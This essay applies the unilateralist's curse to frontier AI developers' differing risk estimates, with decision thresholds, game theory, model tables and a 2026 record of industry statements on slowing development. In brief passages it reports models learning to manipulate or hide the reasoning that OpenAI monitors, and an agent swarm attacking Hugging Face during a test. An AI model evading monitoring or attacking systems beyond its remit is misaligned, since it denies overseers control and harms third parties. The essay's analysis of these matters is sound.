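# Disagreement about catastrophic risk among AI developers and the unilateralist's curse

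## The decision each developer faces and the terms used

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. Many researchers, including some at those companies, think that a sufficiently advanced model could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They disagree widely about how likely that is. Each company decides largely for itself what to train and when, so one company can act on a judgement that all the others reject. The disagreement would do little harm if the companies made these decisions together.

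In a simple example, five developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the frontier of capability, can each carry out the same training run. They want the same things from AI, and all of them would suffer if the run went badly. Their private estimates of the probability of catastrophe if the run goes ahead are 3%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 30%. Each would accept a risk of up to 10% for the benefits it expects. Four developers therefore decline, but the developer with the 3% estimate trains the model, and the outcome affects all five and everyone else.

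The case adapts one from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), in which any of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and releases them, and the average temperature falls by almost 1° for all twenty. The "unilateralist's curse" is the tendency of a harmful step to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can take it alone. Nobody in either case is reckless or greedy. "Optimist" and "pessimist" describe only how a developer's estimate compares with its rivals'. The developer at 3% is an optimist and the developer at 30% is a pessimist, and either could be right.

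### What a risk estimate is

A developer's risk estimate, written r, is the probability it gives to a catastrophe if someone takes a specified step, such as starting a training run or releasing a model. The popular term "p(doom)" is looser and refers to the overall chance that AI ends in disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that different people use "doom" to mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability.

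Developers cannot estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire, because there are no past AI catastrophes of this size to count. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that induction from past events fails because extinction through AI is too unlike anything that has happened, and that deduction fails because the necessary theory does not exist. Developers therefore have to rely on judgement.

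A developer that calculates its risk of causing a disaster still has to judge how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Suppose it multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards and gets one chance in a million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that such a figure is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may contain a bad theory, a bad model or an arithmetic mistake. If the developer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and that the risk would then be one in a hundred, the possibility of a flaw adds one chance in 100,000, ten times the calculated figure. Two developers can therefore agree on every line of the same safety argument and still hold values of r that differ about tenfold, because one of them trusts the argument more.

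A developer with a training run ready to start has to act on some view of the risk, even if the probability estimates are poorly supported. The essay's complaint that these estimates lack the justification public policy needs is a strong objection to using them for policy, but it doesn't spare the developer this decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the example of the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When doing nothing is itself one of the options, there is no alternative to rough expert probabilities. By starting the run or holding off, a company acts as if the risk were below or above some acceptable level, a judgement that doesn't require a precise figure.

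What does make a figure useless is the absence of its event, its time horizon and its condition. The best recent illustration is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The survey also asked about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. For that event the median experts' answers were:

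| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the "rapid" scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. A newspaper could truthfully report any figure from 0.08% to 62% in this survey as the experts' view of the danger from AI. Personal estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three from current and former researchers at AI companies: over 10% within a decade, about 50% with no stated time horizon, and 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

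A developer deciding whether to start a training run needs to estimate how much that particular run would add to the probability of catastrophe. Someone can consistently believe that AI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe this century and that next month's run adds a hundredth of a percentage point. A person's published p(doom) is therefore of little help in deciding whether they should start the run.

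Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues put different versions of a question about extinction to different groups of AI researchers, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate was 5% for "future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 10% for human inability to control AI systems causing the same outcome. But the second event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. The same paper cites an experiment in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart when researchers asked about AI risk in different ways. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys in the field.

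Differences in wording do not explain the whole disagreement, because researchers disagreed widely even when they answered the same question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the spread of the 1,321 answers to the first of those questions, the one about AI advances in general. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

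### The risk threshold

How low must r be before going ahead makes sense? Let b be the gain if all goes well and L the loss if the run ends in catastrophe, both in the same units and both relative to holding off. The developer expects to gain b with probability 1 − r and to lose L with probability r, so the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − r)b − rL.

This is positive when b is greater than r(b + L), which is to say when

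r < b/(b + L).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, the highest risk estimate at which a developer still judges going ahead to be worth it. With b = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10% and the expected value simplifies to 1 − 10r. In the opening case, the expected value is +0.7 for the developer who estimates the risk at 3%, −0.2 for the one at 12% and −2 for the one at 30%. All five developers use the same b and L, so they act differently only because their estimates of r differ.

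The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to b. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as success is good, the threshold falls to 1%, and at 999 times it falls to 0.1%. Judging by the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, a threshold of 10% would divide the field almost evenly. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. The comparison is loose, since the question concerned all future AI and only 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

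The same formula appears in medicine. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe Pauker and Kassirer's classic model of how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. For AI, holding off corresponds to the treatment and catastrophe to the disease. B is then the loss avoided, L, and H is the gain forgone, b, so the threshold becomes b/(b + L).

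Two warnings from the medical version also apply here. First, the threshold depends on the decision-maker's values as much as on the facts. A developer that gives every unit of loss double weight in effect has an L of 18 instead of 9, which lowers its threshold from 10% to about 5.3%. Second, the classic model assumes that the probability and the outcomes are independent of each other, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show that it gives wrong results when the same outcomes are counted in both. A developer therefore needs to use the same event for the probability and for L. A 62% chance of an accident that kills 50 people belongs with the L of such an accident. A developer that combined that 62% with the L of human extinction would conclude that almost nothing is worth doing.

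The derivation also assumes that holding off has a value of zero, as if nothing happened when a developer declined. That assumption fails in the opening case. If the developer with the 12% estimate knows that a rival will carry out the same run anyway, declining no longer keeps it safe. Its decision then depends on what others do, and describing that requires some terms from game theory.

### Terms for decisions that depend on others

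A pause is a temporary halt or deliberate slowing of training or deployment by one or more developers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to "deliberately pace" development. They added that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards or halts to the capabilities of its models. A company might commit, for instance, not to release a model with a certain level of hacking skill until it has stronger security. Such a policy applies only to the company that wrote it.

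Suppose two developers can each pause or press on. If both pause, each gets 3. If both press on, each gets 1. If only one presses on, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, taking the other players' choices as fixed. Here the best response to pausing is to pause, since 3 is more than 2, and the best response to pressing on is to press on, since 1 is more than 0.

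An equilibrium is a state in which every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody gains by changing course alone. This game has two equilibria, one in which both developers pause and one in which both continue. It is therefore a coordination game, a game that has more than one stable outcome and in which each player wants to hold back only if the others do. In a pause equilibrium, every developer pauses and none expects to gain by resuming alone.

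If a developer that presses on alone gets 4 instead of 2, pressing on becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. A joint pause is then no longer an equilibrium, even though both developers would still prefer it, at 3 each, to a race at 1 each. An outsider who watched two companies press on could not tell which of the two games they were in, but the remedies differ. A credible assurance that the other developer will pause is enough to make pausing worthwhile in the coordination game. The same assurance doesn't make pausing worthwhile in the second game, because each developer does better by pressing on while its rival pauses.

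The payoffs in a real race are expected values rather than fixed numbers like these, and each developer computes them with its own r. Two companies in identical circumstances can therefore believe they are playing different games.

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Developers have a common prior if they would all have given the claim the same probability before seeing any of the evidence. If careful reasoners with a common prior disagree, they must have seen different evidence. Without a common prior, two developers can read the same test report and still disagree because one of them thought catastrophe very unlikely to begin with. Bostrom and colleagues regard the assumption of identical priors as problematic in practice, and they observe that people often still disagree after being thoroughly briefed on the same facts.

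### Beliefs, stakes and abilities

Developers with the same r can still act differently. Suppose two companies both put the risk of a run at 8%. One has b = 1 and L = 9, so its threshold is 10% and it goes ahead. The other has the same b but an L of 19, so its threshold is 5% and it holds off. They differ only in their stakes, meaning what they stand to gain and lose. A company and the public can differ in the same way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth, which is a risk threshold for society as a whole. A company's own b and L may give a different threshold.

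Developers can also differ in ability. One may hold off because it lacks the chips for the run, in which case its restraint isn't evidence of how dangerous it thinks the run is. Or one may be better at making models safe. Both might then agree that the risk is 4% if the more skilled developer does the run and 12% if the other does. These figures describe different actions, so the gap between them isn't a disagreement about risk.

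Disagreement here means that developers assign different probabilities to the same event following the same step. The opening case isolates this difference in belief by giving all five developers the same run, the same b and the same L. Bostrom and colleagues also isolate it in their model, where every agent acts for the common good and the value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it. Real companies differ in all of these respects at once, so the isolation is artificial. It does show that the problem does not come only from greed, because if all five companies were charities with the same risk estimates, the one at 3% would still start the run.

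## What AI developers say about the risk and the pace

Few leaders of AI companies have put a number on the danger, and those who have seldom said what event or period they meant. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the longest record of giving estimates. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. Asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). These figures leave no probability for outcomes in between, so they are hard to read as a careful estimate of any particular catastrophe.

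Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That article also gives figures for Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI, but none for Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has described the risk only in words, calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high" in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He remains optimistic because he expects humanity to rally against the danger as it grows.

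| Leader | Estimate | Event | Horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | 10% or 20% | AI goes wrong | None given | July 2023 |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | September 2025 |
| Hubinger (Anthropic) | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Musk (xAI) | Up to 20% | AI destroys the world | None given | By June 2025 |
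| Pichai (Google) | No number | "Underlying risk" is "pretty high" | None given | 2025 |

The closest thing to an estimate from Meta comes from Yann LeCun, who led AI research there before founding AMI Labs. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Only Hubinger's estimate is specific enough to compare with a survey. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe, assuming rapid progress. Hubinger's estimate is more than twice that, even though it is for a worse catastrophe over a shorter period.

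Every number in the table is at least 10%, the threshold in the opening case, yet Anthropic and xAI kept training models. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a single training run adds only part of the overall risk. The decision to proceed also depends on values. Musk said in July 2025 that AI would most likely turn out well, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Someone who feels that way may go ahead at a risk that would stop others.

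The table contains no low estimates, although the unilateralist's curse depends on the lowest estimate in the group. A leader who privately puts the risk at 1% has little reason to announce it, because a 1% chance of extinction would still alarm most people. The published figures therefore probably omit the developers whose estimates most affect the pace.

### The exchange of July to November 2026

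The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI development but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

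Someone who puts the risk at 2% could sign such a statement as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, because having the option to slow down doesn't commit anyone to using it. The signatories' personal comments differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Commenting on a later copy of the statement, Ilya Sutskever supported the idea but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, counted Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down, a weaker position than wanting to slow down now.

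OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because the models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they could do more without writing it down.

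He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that he was not claiming that greatly accelerating this research was right for the field as a whole. In game theory terms, he described a best response to what rivals were doing and said he might prefer a different joint outcome.

Six days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlike his 25%, this warning includes an event, a scale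 and a period, so observers can judge by September 2027 whether AI systems have come close to that capability. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, outside evaluators to check that they had, and governments to help with coordination.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Musk also said development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but thought OpenAI could act without waiting for a law.

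On 15 September, Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry slowdown, arguing that each lab has both the responsibility and the incentive to slow itself when safety requires it (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He wrote that users will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm their systems do. His example was Meta's Muse model, which the company had held back for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same.

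Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the case for slowing down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his argument that safety is a problem for engineers and that people can control AI systems because people build them. Although he regarded the current fears as a distraction, he said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

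In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost.

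These doubts are closer to a risk estimate in the strict sense than any p(doom) is, because they concern a specific step, the release of particular models. They also suggest that a developer may not have a single value of r, since its staff may disagree as widely as rival companies do. The company then acts on the estimate of whoever makes the decision. However, Mills's sources were anonymous, and her report doesn't show what share of the staff holds these views.

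On 30 November both companies published new statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation. He argued that the risk depends on how people build AI and that the right choices can make it very small, and he rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

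This view is compatible with his earlier 25% estimate. If the chance of disaster is 2% when developers and governments choose well and 50% when they choose badly, someone who thinks there is a 52% chance that they will choose well should put the overall risk at about 25%. Amodei has published no such breakdown, but the example shows how he can call the risk both large and avoidable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice can make the risk small, and that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if he is right. The objection identifies a real gap, because the case for building carefully depends on the risk being low if developers and governments choose well.

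In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The Business Times quotes this passage in *‘Beyond our control’*. If Altman and Brockman are right, the careful development that Amodei describes would not be enough above some level of capability.

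### What the developers still disagree about

The case for a coordinated slowdown assumes that the risk is high, that extra time would make AI safer, that a developer cannot simply take that time alone, and that enough rivals would slow down too. Most of the 2026 dispute was about the last three assumptions.

Amodei changed his own position largely because he came to think that extra time would be more useful. He wrote in September that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak models of that period. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two spent studying far more capable models could greatly reduce the risk. Although he had already put the chance of things going wrong at 10% or 20% in 2023, he did not favour a slowdown then.

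Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI systems, for instance to secure computer networks before attackers can exploit them. He didn't think this justified racing whatever the consequences. Two people who agree on how risky a new model is can therefore still disagree about delaying it, if one of them expects it to do more for defence.

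Zuckerberg disagreed with the petition's signatories about whether a developer can slow down alone. The signatories, who included Meta's own chief scientist, described intense competitive pressure not to do so. Zuckerberg pointed to the Muse delay as proof that a company can. His example supports the claim that a company can sometimes accept a delay of a few months, but it doesn't show that a leading company could accept a longer one while its rivals caught up. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, drew a much stronger conclusion, that Meta's refusal to take part had ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown.

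The question of whether rivals would also slow down or pause extends to other countries. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Amodei shares part of this worry, and rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he disagrees with Bessent about partial slowing, and argued in a passage quoted by ABC News that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

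Huang disagrees about the risk itself. His argument that people can control what they build assumes that they come to understand a system by building it. Pachocki denied this in his essay. He described AI as "grown more than designed", the result of repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and wrote that humans cannot fully describe how the resulting system behaves. If he is right, having built a system is poor evidence that people can control it.

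By December 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all endorsed some form of slowing, but they had not agreed on how much. Suppose two developers both put the risk at 15% at the current speed and would accept at most 10%. One thinks halving the speed would cut the risk to 8%, and the other thinks it would cut it only to 12%. Both can sincerely sign a call to slow down, but at half speed the first would be satisfied and the second would want to slow further. Developers who agree that the present pace is too fast may therefore still disagree about the risk at slower speeds, which becomes apparent when they have to choose a new pace.

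AI developers also differ over who should enforce the limits. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) contrasts Amodei's appeal to Congress with the statement in which OpenAI explained neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### How far statements reveal beliefs

All these positions come from people with money and influence at stake. Critics of Anthropic suspect regulatory capture, in which an established company helps to write rules that burden its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, according to UA.News. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, which gave the critics another argument. Warnings can also advertise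 a product's power. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and Axios reported that many people saw it as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. In response to the charge of capture, the economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that companies usually win favourable rules slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is public.

Developers also have reasons to understate the risk. A frank estimate could frighten investors, and a court might later treat it as evidence that the company knew its product was dangerous. The pressure from investors may be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day Amodei called for government power to halt development, although they were also recovering from a fall the week before. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's share prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity"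 among its risk factors, but this is weak evidence of the company's own estimate, because companies list even remote dangers to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

An observer can weigh a statement by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if the speaker holds the belief than if the speaker does not. Suppose the observer is initially 50% confident that a chief executive puts the risk above 10%. If 90% of worried executives would issue a public warning, and 60% of unworried ones would do so for commercial reasons, the ratio is 1.5, and a warning raises the observer's confidence only to 60%. If the executive instead does something against their own interests, which 30% of worried executives would do but only 3% of unworried ones, the ratio is 10, and the observer's confidence rises to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an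 observer should give more weight to statements and acts that hurt the speaker.

By this standard, some of the 2026 record is fairly strong evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September because he believed that his employer and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who was in charge of Anthropic's research on aligning superintelligence, made a damaging admission at the same time when he wrote that the company had no plan yet for doing it. Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July, 267 did so anonymously. They gained no publicity, and some presumably feared that being named would harm them. Amodei worked on AI risk as early as 2016, before he had a company that could benefit from regulation or publicity.

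Calls for rules that would bind everyone are weaker evidence, because a company loses little by supporting a rule that its rivals must also follow and that may never pass. A company's lobbying can also contradict its public statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Altman's change of tone is harder to dismiss, because a call for limits reveals more when it comes from a long-standing advocate of acceleration than from a long-standing critic. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him admitting that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position" for him.

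The same caution applies to those who oppose a slowdown. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use for training, so Huang would have a reason to resist a slowdown whatever he thought of the risk. Meta was still catching up with the leaders when Zuckerberg wrote, and an industry-wide limit might have kept it behind them. Zuckerberg's public statements are consistent with a low risk estimate, but also with sharing Amodei's estimate and having more faith in liability law.

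Developers have difficulty judging one another. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI acknowledged in its November statement that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards.

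## How the most optimistic judgement comes to decide for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues use a simple mathematical model of the unilateralist's curse to calculate the chance of a mistaken step for any number of agents. AI developers meet only some of the model's assumptions, which affects when an optimist determines how fast the others move.

### The model

Suppose N agents can each take the same step, such as starting a particular training run. The step's true value for the common good, V*, is negative if the step would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V*, but each agent forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d, which is independent of the other agents' errors. All of them want what is best for everyone, so each acts if its own estimate is above zero and otherwise holds back.

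An agent holds back when V* + d is zero or less, which means that its error is no greater than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is at most x. A single agent then holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N agents hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one agent acts is therefore

1 − F(−V*)^N.

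If V* = −1 and the errors follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), an agent acts only if its error exceeds +1. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single agent acts mistakenly about 16% of the time. Two agents both hold back with probability 0.841², or about 0.708, which leaves a 29% chance that at least one acts. The middle column below continues the calculation, and the outer columns repeat it for a milder and a more serious harm.

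| Number of agents | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

At V* = −1, at least one of five agents who would each judge correctly 84% of the time takes the harmful step more often than not, and the chance approaches certainty as N grows. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) give a short proof in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*. Unless errors are too limited for anyone ever to mistake the step for a good one, F(−V*) is below 1, so F(−V*)^N, the chance that nobody acts, shrinks towards zero as N grows.

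The chance that at least one agent acts depends on the size of the errors as well as the number of agents. V* and the typical error affect this chance only through their ratio, so doubling the errors has the same effect as halving the harm. For five agents and a true value of −1, doubling the errors raises the chance from 58% to 84%, and halving them lowers it to 11%. AI developers have no past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, so their errors are probably large.

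The expected result for the group is the value of the step times the chance that someone takes it. For five agents this comes to −0.42 in the left column, −0.58 in the middle and −0.22 on the right. On these figures a moderately harmful step does the group more expected harm than a terrible one, because almost everyone recognises the terrible one. However, the figures assume that errors follow a bell curve, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that rare and extreme disasters leave little data, so people's conclusions depend heavily on the models they choose, and different actors reach very different views. If large errors are more common than the bell curve implies, a mistaken optimist is more likely to take a terrible step than the right-hand column suggests.

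The five developers in the opening case fit the model quite closely. By the earlier formula, 1 − 10r, they value the run at +0.7, −0.2, −0.5, −1 and −2, with a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of about 1. If the true value is also −0.6, and the errors are normal with that standard deviation, there is an 80% chance that at least one of five developers will go ahead, which makes the case a typical result of separate decisions.

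The model doesn't show that V* is negative for any actual step in AI, and if a step is good, having more agents helps. At V* = +1, a single agent wrongly holds back 16% of the time, while five independent agents all hold back only about once in 10,000 times. Someone who thinks the benefits of AI justify the present pace can therefore accept the whole model and see nothing to fix. But when nobody knows whether a step is good or bad, separate decisions work worse than a single one. Suppose a step is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. One agent deciding alone gains 0.34 on average, five agents deciding separately gain 0.21, and ten gain 0.09, because extra agents raise the chance of taking a bad step much more than the chance of taking a good one.

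### Auctions, juries and good intentions

Economists knew a version of this problem, the winner's curse, long before anyone applied it to dangerous technology. In an auction for something whose value is uncertain but the same for every bidder, the winner is usually the bidder with the highest estimate, and that estimate is usually too high. Thaler (1988) notes that the winner is more likely to have overestimated the prize when there are more rivals. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* reports that the curse grew worse with more bidders and with more uncertainty about the value, the same two influences shown in the table above. An auction winner who overestimates the prize loses their own money, whereas a developer that overestimates the value of a training run exposes everyone to the loss.

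The model is also closely related to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each member of a group is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. At V* = −1, each agent is right with probability 0.84, so the majority in a group of five is wrong only 3% of the time, and in a group of nine only 0.7%. Yet there is a 79% chance that at least one of the nine is wrong, and one wrong judgement is enough to cause the mistake if any agent can act alone.

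These numbers don't depend on greed, but self-interest can make things worse. A selfish agent may act because it would benefit at others' expense, and it may also overestimate that benefit.

The most optimistic agent can decide for everyone even when the agents have no general bias towards optimism. In the model, each agent is as likely to underestimate the value of the step as to overestimate it. Even a general bias towards caution gives only limited protection. If every agent's estimate is on average half a unit too low, the chance that at least one takes the step when V* = −1 falls from 58% to 29% for five agents, but with ten agents it is 50%. Agents could protect themselves better by acting only on estimates well above zero, though in the basic model each acts on any estimate above zero.

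### What happens when developers share their errors

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for AI companies. They read much of the same research, hire from the same small pool of people and run similar tests. Deciding in secret does not guarantee that their errors are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out about voters, people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking. Dietrich and List make a similar point in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* about courtrooms and many expert panels, whose members all judge from the same evidence.

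The simplest way to describe such errors is to split each one into a shared part and a part of the developer's own. Let ρ be the correlation between any two developers' errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. Heiny, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications*, use the standard formula for values of this kind:

error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part.

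Both parts have a standard deviation of 1, and so does the total. The shared part is the same for every developer, so their estimates differ only because of the second term. The spread between developers is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. At ρ = 0.75, it is half as wide.

The highest estimate shrinks towards the group in the same way. A proof in *The graph alignment problem* (2024) shows that the largest of several equally correlated normal values is the shared term plus √(1 − ρ) times the largest of the independent parts. With five independent developers, the most optimistic one overestimates the value by 1.16 on average. At ρ = 0.75 that falls to 0.58. The chance that at least one developer takes a step with a true value of −1 falls too:

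| Correlation ρ | Five developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Even when the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.75, five developers are about twice as likely as a single one to take the harmful step. At ρ = 1 they behave as one developer and the curse disappears, but there is still a 16% chance that they are all wrong together. The chance that all five mistake the harmful step for a good one rises from about one in 10,000 with independent errors to about 4% at ρ = 0.75.

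Shared data and a shared culture therefore make it less likely that one outlier decides for everyone, but more likely that no developer objects. This also means that an outsider cannot judge the accuracy of the developers' risk estimates from how closely they agree. If five companies all put the risk of a run between 4% and 6%, they might have measured it well, or they might all rely on the same flawed test. The public disagreement in 2026, for instance between Pachocki and Huang over whether people understand the systems they build, suggests that AI developers are some way from ρ = 1, but it doesn't show how large their common error is.

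### From a single act to a continuing pace

The model describes one act that any agent can take. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits, one of them did, and the population grew out of control. Releasing a trained AI model for public download is a similar act, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

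AI development is a long series of training runs and releases. Suppose five developers face five steps in a row, each worth −1, and make new, independent errors at each step. The group then has only a 1.3% chance of declining all five. In practice, a developer that is optimistic about one run will probably be optimistic about the next. At the extreme, if every developer repeats its own error at each step, there is a 42% chance that nobody takes any of the steps and a 58% chance that the group takes all of them. The expected number of harmful steps is 2.9 in both cases. Lasting differences in outlook therefore don't reduce the average harm, but they concentrate it in cases where one developer is badly wrong.

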